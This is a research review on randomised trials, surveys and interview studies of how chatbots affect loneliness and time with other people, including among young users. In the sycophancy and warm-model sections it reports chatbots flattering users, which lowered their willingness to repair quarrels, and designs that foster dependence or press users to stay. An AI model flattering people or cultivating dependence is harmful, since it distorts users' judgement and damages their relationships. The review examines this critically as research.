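Since 2023, several research groups have run randomised trials of how chatbots affect wellbeing. The volunteers were adults who talked to a chatbot for anything from five minutes in total to a few minutes a day for a month. Chatbots relieved loneliness within 15 minutes but had no clear effect on it after several weeks.

### Relief within fifteen minutes

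In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked online volunteers to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes in one of several ways. Loneliness fell by 7 points both among those who talked to an AI companion and among those who talked to another volunteer. It fell by 10 among those who talked to the AI companion but believed it was a person. It fell by 3 among those who watched YouTube, which could be due to chance, and rose by 5 among those who sat alone doing nothing.

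The researchers conclude that the companion did as well as a human partner. But only 54 people talked to the companion and 46 to another person, too few to detect a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation (SD). The human partners were also strangers doing the same paid task, not friends.

In a larger experiment on what makes a chatbot comforting, De Freitas and colleagues assigned 1,381 adults to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. A warm companion called Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and an assistant told to avoid emotional replies lowered it by 2.1. A chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion left it almost unchanged. People who talked to Jessie felt much more "heard", and this accounted for most of the companion's advantage.

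Asking people about loneliness before a chat may hint at the answer the researchers want afterwards, so in another experiment 713 adults answered the questions only after chatting. Those who had talked to the companion were 0.40 SD less lonely than those who had talked to the limited chatbot.

In a week-long experiment, 314 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes every day, while 362 others only answered the daily questions. Each chat lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, but the relief did not build up. The chatbot users averaged 37 points before their chats, while the comparison group scored 37 on the second day and 33 on the fifth. By the next session, the users seem to have been about as lonely as people who had not chatted.

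An hour of relief may be well worth having for a lonely user. It also gives her a reason to return the next evening, so a company could retain users very well with a product that leaves their loneliness unchanged from week to week.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A new voice mode prompted OpenAI's first study of its users' emotional wellbeing, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some outside testers had told the humanlike voice that they would miss it. OpenAI's safety researchers joined a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find out whether such a voice affected people's lives.

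In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial. They asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and analysed data from 981 of them, with an average age of 40. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned people to receive daily prompts on personal topics, receive daily prompts on non-personal topics or talk about anything they chose. At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

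The assigned conditions changed the conversations substantially. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group and 10% in the open-ended group. ChatGPT was empathetic in 47% of its text messages and 29% of its neutral-voice messages. But the paper's revised abstract reports that no assigned condition had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

This result is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT makes people lonely, because everyone in the trial used it. Participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but so were the people in De Freitas's week-long study who only filled in questionnaires. The trial was also too small to detect subtle differences. With about 327 people in each voice or text group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 SD, more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook. Adjusting for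 people's starting scores helps, but probably not enough to detect an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook.

### Why reports get the heavy-use finding wrong

Participants had to chat for five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked. Those who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use. Engadget reported in *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* that higher use had "led to" loneliness and reduced socialising.

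Readers may understandably take the link between minutes of use and loneliness as causal because it comes from a randomised trial. But the researchers randomised the voice and the topic, not the number of minutes. Suppose a woman's relationship ends in the second week. She has more empty evenings, so she talks to ChatGPT for an hour a night, and she is lonelier at the end of the month. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for the effect of her breakup, because she wasn't lonely then.

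OpenAI described the links with extended use as correlations, not causal effects. Fang said the researchers were wary of people drawing too strong a conclusion from them, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. De Freitas and colleagues found the opposite correlation in their week-long study, where people who sent more messages felt more relief. Neither correlation shows what would happen if someone else set how long a person chatted.

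A related problem affects some results about the assigned conditions. The full text of the MIT paper says that typing led to worse outcomes than voice among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But people chose to spend longer in the voice modes, so someone who chats for ten minutes a day may be an unusually keen user in the text group and an ordinary one in a voice group. Comparing people with equal usage therefore brings back the differences between people that random assignment had removed.

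Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months. Their doubts about cause and effect were reasonable, but OpenAI could have resolved them by showing the prompt to a random half of heavy users and asking both halves how they felt a month later.

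### Warmer and colder versions of one model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports an experiment with relationship-seeking chatbots that was twice as large as the MIT trial. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted it while the model wrote. This produced five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, which they assigned to users at random. Users could not easily change their version by asking it to behave differently.

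The 2,028 participants were a representative sample of UK adults. They talked with chatbots for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their emotional lives or British politics. Only some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and people never found them more helpful. But users of the warmer versions became more attached. They were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month, even as they felt less understood by the chatbot. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, and the researchers calculate that the typical commercial model released in 2025 was nearly as warm.

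None of this changed wellbeing on average. Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD between the warmer and colder versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD, and the difference in social health was too small to distinguish from zero. This result is much more precise than the MIT one, and it makes a sizeable average harm from a month with a warmer chatbot unlikely. However, it applies only to short daily chats, and it compares a warmer chatbot with a colder one rather than with no chatbot.

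The subject of the conversations made a small difference. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 SD lower among people who had discussed their emotions than among those who had discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had chatted only once. In that comparison, the political group had improved and the emotional group had not changed, which suggests that emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than causing direct harm. This evidence is weaker because people were not randomly assigned between the studies.

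Giving the chatbot memory had no effect on wellbeing or on how much people liked it. Users with the warmer versions felt that the chatbot was more tailored to them, even when it had no memory.

Some participants may be at risk in a way that the averages don't show. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but became sadder at parting from it. The researchers treat this pattern in questionnaire answers as an early signal of dependence, though it is not a diagnosis. They estimate that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one, and for every 11 when the warmer version was combined with emotional topics.

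### A companion app compared with word games

The trials described so far used chatbots that researchers had set up. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika, a commercial companion. They recruited 183 people aged 18 to 72 and asked them to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both activities involved typing alone on a screen and came with advertisements for a subscription.

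Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more, so it rules out a large change in either direction but not a modest one.

On days 7 and 14, the Replika group said more often than the word-game group that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. The Replika group averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale and the word-game group about 1.5, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Talking to Replika may have made people want to see their friends, or it may have reminded them of what they lacked. The trial's results are consistent with both explanations.

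People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends. But their scores on a separate questionnaire about their social lives were no higher. A company that asks users whether its companion has helped them may therefore get a favourable answer even when nothing measurable has changed.

### A chatbot or a stranger

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied whom people want to confide in next. In two experiments, adults with an average age of about 41 recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other at random, regardless of their preference. The 944 people in the analysis each exchanged messages with their partner for five minutes.

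People who had asked for the AI rated it well above a human stranger, but those who had asked for a human did not find the AI more empathetic or enjoyable than a person. In a separate check, the AI's messages to both groups were equally empathetic. Chatbots may therefore have seemed to give better emotional support than people in earlier studies partly because the participants were happy to talk to a machine.

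Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues emphasise that talking to AI makes people more willing to do so again. But judging by the sample sizes in the paper, 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had asked for an AI at the start. On these figures, five minutes with a stranger cut the share choosing AI by 17 percentage points, while the AI conversation hardly changed it. This comparison is approximate because the two questions differed slightly.

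The strangers' advantage may have come from disproving people's fear of being judged. Many people preferred the AI because they thought a human would judge them, but after the conversation they rated their human partner as much less judgemental than they had expected. A shy teenager who confides only in a chatbot would not discover this, though nobody has tested whether the effect holds for teenagers. However, people who had asked for a human found the stranger less supportive than they had hoped.

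Shi and colleagues also analysed a question from the MIT and OpenAI trial that the first paper had not covered. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues. In the group assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43%, and the share choosing a human fell from 83% to 72%. Neither share changed much in the non-personal group.

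This is evidence that the subject of a conversation can change people's preferences even when their loneliness stays the same. However, 32% of the personal group chose AI at the start, compared with only 20% of the non-personal group, a gap that chance rarely produces between groups of this size. The analysis covers 981 of the more than 2,500 people who enrolled, so different kinds of people may have remained in each group. The researchers adjusted for the initial preference, but they could not adjust for every other difference. Participants also only stated their preferences, and nobody checked whom they turned to in real life.

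### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* provides the most direct experimental evidence that a company's metric can conflict with its users' interests. The researchers asked people to rate the AI's advice and also measured how it affected a quarrel.

In one experiment, about 800 adults imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or challenged them. In another, 800 adults discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people who got sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were right. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones.

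Yet people gave the model that had this effect higher ratings, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two versions by ratings or return visits would probably release the sycophantic one.

The experiments measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right not to apologise, since the researchers heard only one side. That objection does not apply to the imagined disputes, where outsiders had already blamed the person the participants played, and the effect was larger there.

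Warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate. When Kirk and colleagues steered their model from the coldest setting they tested to the warmest, its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. Both settings were more extreme than those in the month-long trial. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier to relieve loneliness may also make it worse at advising a user who has hurt her friend.

### Why the results differ

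The table summarises the main trials. None of them included anyone under 18.

| Study | Adults analysed | Length | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one session | 713, average age 37 | 15 minutes | Warm companion or very limited chatbot | Loneliness straight afterwards | 0.40 SD lower with the companion |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 676, average age about 40 | 15 minutes a day | Companion or questionnaires only | Loneliness after each chat | About 5 points out of 100 lower |
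| Fang and colleagues | 981, average age 40 | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or voice, and different topics | Loneliness, time with people, dependence, problematic use | None detected |
| Shi and colleagues, same trial | 981, average age 40 | 28 days | Personal or non-personal topics | Share choosing AI for personal issues | Up 12 points, or down 1 |
| Shi and colleagues, laboratory | 944, average age about 41 | 5 minutes | AI or human stranger | Share choosing AI next time | 70%, or 46% |
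| Kirk and colleagues | About 2,000, aged 18 and over | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Warmer or colder chatbot | Emotional health; sadness at parting | 0.00 SD; 6 points out of 100 higher |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155, recruited from ages 18–72 | 21 days, 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games | Loneliness and social health | None detected |
| Cheng and colleagues | 800 | One conversation | Sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot | Willingness to repair a real quarrel | 10% lower |

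Most of the apparent contradiction comes from when researchers asked their questions. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt minutes after a chat. Guingrich and Graziano used a longer questionnaire about people's social lives in general, with items such as no longer being close to anyone. A chat can change how lonely someone feels within minutes without changing their answers to such a questionnaire over three weeks. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a wider review by Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), similarly found the strongest evidence for short-term relief of symptoms by chatbots designed as therapy, and described the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness in the long term as still emerging.

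The results also depend on what chatting with a companion is compared with. It is better than sitting alone, relieves loneliness in the moment about as well as talking to a stranger, and is not detectably better or worse than word games over three weeks. None of these trials compared a month of chatting with a month of seeing friends more often. In another trial, paying people to stop using AI made them less lonely and increased their social interaction, which seems to contradict De Freitas's findings. But that trial took AI away from existing users, while De Freitas gave a chatbot to volunteers who might never have sought one out. A chatbot could comfort those volunteers for 15 minutes and still keep existing users from spending time with other people.

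All these trials tested small amounts of use. Participants in the longer ones had to chat for about two to three and a half hours in total, over one to four weeks. Character.AI's chief executive told a court that active users averaged about two hours a day. A trial could find no harm from a few minutes a day even if several hours a day were harmful. Observational research can follow such users for longer, as one 12-month study of Character.AI did, but it doesn't assign anyone to use the product.

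An average effect of zero could also conceal harm to a minority. In Kirk's trial, one additional person in 23 showed signs of dependence. Even if each of these additional people lost half a standard deviation (SD) of wellbeing, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD, well within the trial's margin of error. People who already feel isolated could be overrepresented in this group, but a trial would have to recruit many isolated people to find out.

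### Young adults and minors

Several of these trials included some people aged 18 to 25, but their main results are not broken down by age. In an older trial of young adults, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28 to either Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about 0.44 SD more in the Woebot group. Woebot followed a script and taught specific exercises, so the trial provides little evidence about open-ended companions. Darcy had also founded the company that made Woebot.

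In the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants ended up more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than younger ones. This was only a correlation, but it conflicts with the assumption that susceptibility always falls with age. All the participants were adults, so the trial does not show how a 14-year-old would compare with a 40-year-old.

The closest experimental evidence on minors is about which style of chatbot they prefer. Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a conversation about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend, and in the other it made clear that it was not human. The children more often preferred the friendly version, and those who preferred it reported more stress and anxiety and poorer relationships with family and peers than the others. The children only read the conversations, so the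 study does not show how using such a chatbot would affect them.

Trials with minors are difficult. Researchers normally need a parent's consent, which tends to exclude teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know. Staff must be ready to act at any hour if a participant writes about suicide, so a person or software has to monitor the chats, and teenagers who know this may write less openly. Replika is officially for adults, and Character.AI has closed its open-ended chat to minors, so the products that cause the most concern are unavailable for a lawful trial. Ethics boards would also hesitate to let researchers give a companion to a child who had never used one, or take it away from a child who relied on it.

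The number of participants needed is another obstacle. A simple trial needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook. The planned Bradford trial of social media limits aims to recruit fewer people than that in total.

A safer design would enrol teenagers who already use a general-purpose assistant and randomly assign half of them a more cautious version, such as one that doesn't press them to stay when they say goodbye and challenges them when they have treated a friend badly. Nobody would get a riskier product than the one they already had. OpenAI or Google could run this as an ordinary A/B test on teenagers' accounts, with consent from the teenagers and their parents, and add a short questionnaire on loneliness and friendships at the start and after three months.

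## Whether young people who use chatbots see less of other people

The main trials of chatbots lasted about a month, and friendships rarely end that quickly. They fade as people stop making plans together. Researchers have studied whether chatbots have this effect mostly through surveys, follow-up studies and interviews, in which people choose how much they chat.

### Three hypotheses

Displacement means that users give a chatbot time or emotional investment that would otherwise go to other people. For example, a boy who used to ring his cousin after a bad day tells a character about it instead, and eventually the cousin stops ringing him. Compensation means that users turn to a chatbot because they already lack contact with people, so a lonely girl uses it less once she has friends. The practice hypothesis holds that talking to a chatbot makes it easier to talk to people, so someone who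 has rehearsed an apology with a chatbot is more likely to apologise in person.

| | Displacement | Compensation | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Chatbot use rises, then contact with people falls | Contact is low or falls, then chatbot use rises | Chatbot use rises, then contact rises |
| If the user stops chatting | She sees more of other people | She sees no more of them and feels lonelier | She keeps the skills she has gained |
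| Who should show it most | People with friends to neglect | Isolated people | Shy people with others around them |

The displacement and compensation hypotheses both predict that heavy users see less of other people, so a one-off survey cannot distinguish between them. It also cannot refute the practice hypothesis, because shy people have the most to gain from rehearsing and may start with the fewest friends. Different hypotheses may also be true of different users, or of the same user at different times.

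The typical American teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, so time with a chatbot could mostly replace videos and games rather than time with other people.

### Surveys of loneliness and friendship

The October 2026 Common Sense Media survey covered 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly two in three used chatbots, and more than a third of 9-year-olds had tried one. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children said they used chatbots for help with homework and when they were stressed, lonely or anxious. It also reports that how children used them was linked to their mental health. Children who are compensating for a lack of company would be expected to turn to a chatbot when lonely, but a lonely child may still be using one instead of contacting a friend who would have answered.

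In a separate survey in March, Common Sense Media (2026) found that lonelier children used AI more often for social and emotional support, and that those who struggled to make friends were more likely to practise social skills with it, according to Local News Matters. About one child in ten, and 19% of daily users, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. The polling firm invited children through their parents (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026), so teenagers who hide their chatbot use at home may have been less likely to take part or to answer frankly.

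A survey question from 2025 comes closer to measuring displacement. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about a third of teenage users of AI companions had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI instead of a person. The survey doesn't distinguish teenagers who would otherwise have talked to someone from those who would have kept it to themselves. A 16-year-old who tells a chatbot that she thinks she may be gay might otherwise have told her sister, in which case the chatbot has taken the sister's place. But she might otherwise have told nobody, and talking to the chatbot may help her find the words to tell her sister later.

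### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users for much longer. The Stanford-led team surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Nobody under 18 took part. The 439 were aged 18 to 66, with a median age of 26, so the results combine young and older adults.

The researchers measured wellbeing with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. They also measured intensity of chatbot use, use for companionship, and willingness to disclose personal matters. The intensity measure combined daily time with answers to questions such as whether the characters were part of the user's routine. In the second survey, they also asked how much time people had spent with others in person during the past week.

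The argument for displacement joins several statistical links. Each coefficient gives the difference in one measure, in standard deviations (SD), that goes with a difference of one SD in another. People who used Character.AI more intensely at the start also used it more intensely a year later (0.42). Those with more intense use at the second survey spent less time with other people (−0.17). And those who spent more time with other people had higher wellbeing (0.14), after adjustment for their wellbeing a year earlier. Multiplying the last two coefficients gives the part of the link between use and wellbeing that runs through contact:

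−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024.

A user whose intensity of use was one standard deviation (SD) above average would thus be 0.024 SD lower in wellbeing through reduced contact with other people, a move from the 50th percentile to the 49th. If we start from use at the beginning of the year, we must also multiply by 0.42, which shrinks the effect to −0.01 SD.

The estimated indirect effect of chatbot use on wellbeing, through time spent with other people, is small because chatbot use is only modestly linked to that time, and that time is only modestly linked to wellbeing. How much time people spend with others depends on their jobs, households and many other things. The researchers' model of contact, which included chatbot use, age, gender and relationship status, explained only about 10% of the differences between people. Wellbeing is also fairly stable, and a person's score at the first survey predicted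 their score at the second far better than any of the chatbot measures did.

| Measure of use at the second survey | Use and contact | Contact and wellbeing | Link running through contact | Remaining link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, less in-person contact accounted for about 30% of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing on each measure. Their coefficients therefore do not support their statement that it "mainly explained" the link. The rest of the link was no longer statistically significant once they took contact into account, but it was still more than twice as large as the part that contact accounted for. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the second survey, contact accounted for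 less than a fifth of the link.

The timing of the measurements is a bigger problem. Use at the start of the year had no significant direct link with wellbeing at the end (−0.03 for intensity). Use at the second survey was linked to lower wellbeing, but people reported it in the same questionnaire as their wellbeing and their contact with others. If a man lost his job in the tenth month, he might stop seeing his colleagues, become unhappy and spend his afternoons on Character.AI. His answers would strengthen the links between chatbot use, less contact and lower wellbeing, even though the chatbot had not replaced his colleagues. When the researchers simulated use between the surveys, its link with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start.

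The first survey had no question about in-person contact, so the results cannot show that anyone's contact fell. Heavy chatbot users may have seen fewer people all along. The later question about in-person contact also left out phone calls and messages, which may be how a student keeps up with friends from home.

The study also lost 63% of its participants between the two surveys. Most of them had stopped using the website through which the researchers recruited them. But people who had used Character.AI intensely were less likely to return, as were people with high wellbeing, so contented heavy users were the likeliest to be missing. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, but it cannot remove differences that nobody measured. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this difference should not be read as a decline, because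 the first figure includes 743 people who did not take the second survey.

The results are equally compatible with chatbots displacing time with other people and with people turning to chatbots to compensate after their lives had got worse. Among the 331 participants who kept using chatbots, the number who described the relationship as companionship rose from 173 to 217. Intense use at the start predicted more companionship and more self-disclosure a year later, even after adjusting for earlier levels of both. If displacement does occur, it may therefore affect people who started using chatbots only for fun. Older participants moved further towards companionship than younger ones, so this shift is not limited to young people.

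### Two studies of young people in China

Asking people whether a chatbot has replaced their friends seems a simple way around these difficulties. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, asked 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had recently used a companion app. Heavier users were lonelier (a correlation of 0.35) and more inclined to say that AI had replaced time with people (0.44). This perceived replacement statistically accounted for about a third of the link between use and loneliness.

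Part of the result comes from the wording. One item asks people whether they arrange fewer meetings because they often chat with AI, and someone who seldom chats with AI is unlikely to agree. Chatbot use explained about 20% of the variation in how much people blamed AI for lost contact, but only about 1% of the variation in how often they said they met friends or family (a correlation of −0.11). Xiao therefore treats the answers about lost contact as a record of how people perceive their lives, not as evidence that they see less of others.

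That perception may still matter. Its link with loneliness was about four times as strong among people who define themselves largely through close relationships as among people who do so to a much smaller degree. Some students could therefore be distressed by a drop in contact that others would hardly notice.

Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students aged 17 to 24 three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. The students used general-purpose assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek for an average of 39 minutes a day. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, after adjustment for earlier loneliness and depression. But feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety about social situations at the next survey, and that anxiety predicted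 more loneliness.

The fall in loneliness was clear only among students who already had good support from family and friends, whereas the simplest form of compensation would have the least supported students gaining most. Perhaps students use chatbots to work out what to say to friends, which would be of little use to those who have none. Hu did not measure how often students met other people, so this is a guess, and the rise in social anxiety does not show that they avoided anyone.

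Repeated surveys are better than a single one at showing what came first. But Hu's method cannot fully separate changes in a student from lasting differences between students, and classmates may have resembled one another in ways that make the results look more certain than they are. The share of students who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression scale also rose from 55% to 73% between the second and third surveys, which is hard to reconcile with how little the average score and the spread of scores changed. The study therefore deserves less weight than its size suggests.

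### Teenagers' own accounts

All these follow-up studies are of adults or students, the youngest aged 17. The most detailed evidence on younger teenagers comes from what they write online. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), a Drexel University study, analysed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI. The teenagers gave their ages as 13 to 17 and wrote the posts between January 2023 and April 2025, before the company closed open-ended chat to minors.

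Some posts described chatbots taking the place of other people. One teenager regretted no longer answering the friend who had introduced them to the app. Another had come to prefer talking to bots, felt empty when they tried to quit, and found people less appealing. In all, 24 posts described damaged relationships or growing isolation, and 16 described giving up hobbies such as drawing. Teenagers also wrote about missed sleep, skipped classes and falling grades.

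The same number of posts, 24, gave loneliness or isolation as a reason for starting to use the app. Some teenagers had begun after a break-up, and others wanted a parental figure because their own parents seemed to dislike them. One used romantic, parental and best-friend characters to compensate for closeness they were too frightened to ask people for, then felt more isolated because the characters were only AI.

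Another 18 posts described using Character.AI less after making friends, starting a job or finding a partner. One teenager saw no point in role-playing with a bot after getting a boyfriend. This fits the compensation explanation and suggests that, for some users, even heavy use ends when life improves. But 15 posts described quitting and then returning, often when the writer felt low.

These counts don't measure how common each experience is. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "quit" and "unhealthy", so contented users are largely missing. People also don't mention everything relevant in one post. The 24 posts about lost relationships are 7.6% of a collection chosen for its talk of overuse, and the share among all teenage users could be much lower. The posts do show that some teenagers believe they lost friends because of a chatbot, and how they think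 it happened.

A second Drexel analysis, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, drew on 3,930 posts from a search of 260 Reddit communities. Software classified posts by whether a teenager had probably written them, and nobody verified the posters' ages. The researchers set the software to prioritise passages about dependence, distress and the replacement of human support, but the passages also described comfort, exploring identity and rehearsing relationships. Users who knew the companion was artificial still described guilt towards it and grief when it changed.

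### What young users say they gain

*How do teens really use AI companions?*, by Blake, Velloso and Carter, gives a different picture, based on 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat platform. The researchers spent more than eight months there between July 2024 and March 2025. They found teenagers using characters for comfort, for creative work, and for trying out identities or reworking difficult situations. One had written a saga as long as three books. Enthusiasts are probably as over-represented in that community as unhappy users are in the Drexel collection, so we can't generalize from either forum to the average teenager.

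The Discord posts show teenagers using chatbots to explore identity. Some made copies of themselves with superpowers or a kinder view of their own worth. Others gave a character their own mental health problems and looked at them from the outside. They also based characters on people they knew, such as an annoying sister or a toxic friend, and replayed scenes with them. Blake and colleagues argue that calling all of this "companionship" hides what the teenagers were doing. A girl who spends an evening inventing a troupe of travelling actors with a chatbot may see less of other people that evening, as she might if she spent it writing a novel.

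Practicing social situations with a chatbot is the benefit most directly related to human contact. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 11% of teenagers had used AI companions to build up courage and stand up for themselves, according to CBS News. Learning whether that courage lasts requires asking people later. Chen and Hiniker (2026) did this in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewing 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Each interview lasted about an hour, and most participants also shared key moments from their chat histories.

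One woman texted her AI companion every night during the summer before college, and stopped playing video games and joining calls with her friends. At college, she approached people she would otherwise have felt too awkward to talk to, and she made many good friends. She credited the companion's pep talks. A survey would have recorded her companion use as displacing time with friends in the summer but as social practice in the autumn.

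Others described more specific lessons. A woman of 20 learned to tell a boyfriend at once when he had upset her, instead of staying silent until she exploded. A woman of 21, from a family in which people lashed out when they were frustrated, learned to recognise her anger and pause before acting on it. Yet she now found it harder to comfort other people, after so many conversations in which the chatbot comforted her and she got little practice at listening to someone else's feelings.

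Several of the 16 valued having support when nobody else was available. One autistic man saw a therapist twice a week and sometimes had meltdowns between sessions. His family would suggest he use his companion app, and after about 20 minutes he would come back to the living room calm, so in his case using the chatbot helped him rejoin other people. A woman whose friends lived in other cities avoided the anxiety of waiting for their replies by using a chatbot.

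The availability of AI can also give people a reason not to ask other people for help. One woman tried not to talk to her friends and family about her problems for fear of boring them. She told an AI instead, though she suspected she should talk to them more. One man stopped taking medication and going to therapy after his AI companion helped him with anxiety. He was pleased with the result, but Chen and Hiniker point out that patients should usually make such decisions with a therapist.

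### Romance with an AI and interest in human partners

Some people who use chatbots for romance also have a human partner. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30, in which about 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. These users might give their human partners less attention as a result. One of the interviewed women said that talking to her chatbot companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, though she did not consider it a big problem.

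Participants' expectations of relationships also changed. Some had learned what they wanted, such as a partner who listens, or what to avoid, such as possessiveness. Others compared people with an AI they had designed to suit themselves. One man wished a future girlfriend could be more obedient. A woman who had never had a human relationship thought she could accept an arranged marriage without love, because her AI companion had already given her an ideal romance. Neither would necessarily see fewer people as a result, so researchers would miss the change if they only counted hours spent with others.

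Seven of the 16 had broken up with their AI companion, and five of those seven had gone back. The woman who had turned to an AI after a break-up spent more time with her friends as she recovered, and deleted the app about two months later. Another participant returned after roughly a year because he was lonely. He thought he would need his companions less if he had a fuller social life or a partner.

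Interviews like these can reveal mechanisms that researchers would not have thought to include in a questionnaire, and the order in which people remember events, but they cannot show how common these experiences are or what would have happened without the AI. The woman who made friends at college, for example, might have made them anyway. The researchers also recruited largely from online communities devoted to companion apps, which are unlikely to include people who found such a relationship brief and forgettable.

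### A study that could separate the hypotheses

Researchers could learn much more by assigning people to change how much they use chatbots and measuring their contact with other people before, during and after the change. The trial that paid people to stop using AI was a first step. Its participants interacted more with others, which suggests that AI use had been displacing some of their social contact. Heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial also spent less time with other people, but they had chosen how much to chat, so chatting may not have been the cause.

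A fuller study might recruit people aged 16 to 25 who already discuss personal matters with a chatbot, some of them isolated and some with many friends. For the first month, they would use chatbots as usual. A phone app would ask them at random moments whom they were with and whom they had called or messaged, since people remember such things poorly at the end of a week. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of three groups for three months. One group would carry on as before. Another would stop having personal conversations with chatbots but still use them for help with schoolwork. In the last group, the chatbot would help each person prepare for one real conversation a week, such as asking a classmate to meet up, and then end the session.

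If the displacement explanation is right, people who stop chatting should see more of others, especially if they had friends to go back to. If the compensation explanation is right, they should see no more of others and feel lonelier, especially if they were isolated. If practice works, the rehearsal group should have more of the conversations they had been putting off, and should still be having them after the sessions end. The researchers would keep the phone questions going for a month after everyone could chat freely again, because they couldn't distinguish a lasting skill from a temporary effect of the prompts while the prompts continued.

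Such a study need not be very large. If time with other people has a standard deviation of 90 minutes a day, a simple comparison would need about 565 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-minute difference (0.17 SD). Participants would need a way to resume their chats if they were struggling, and staff would have to follow up with anyone in danger.

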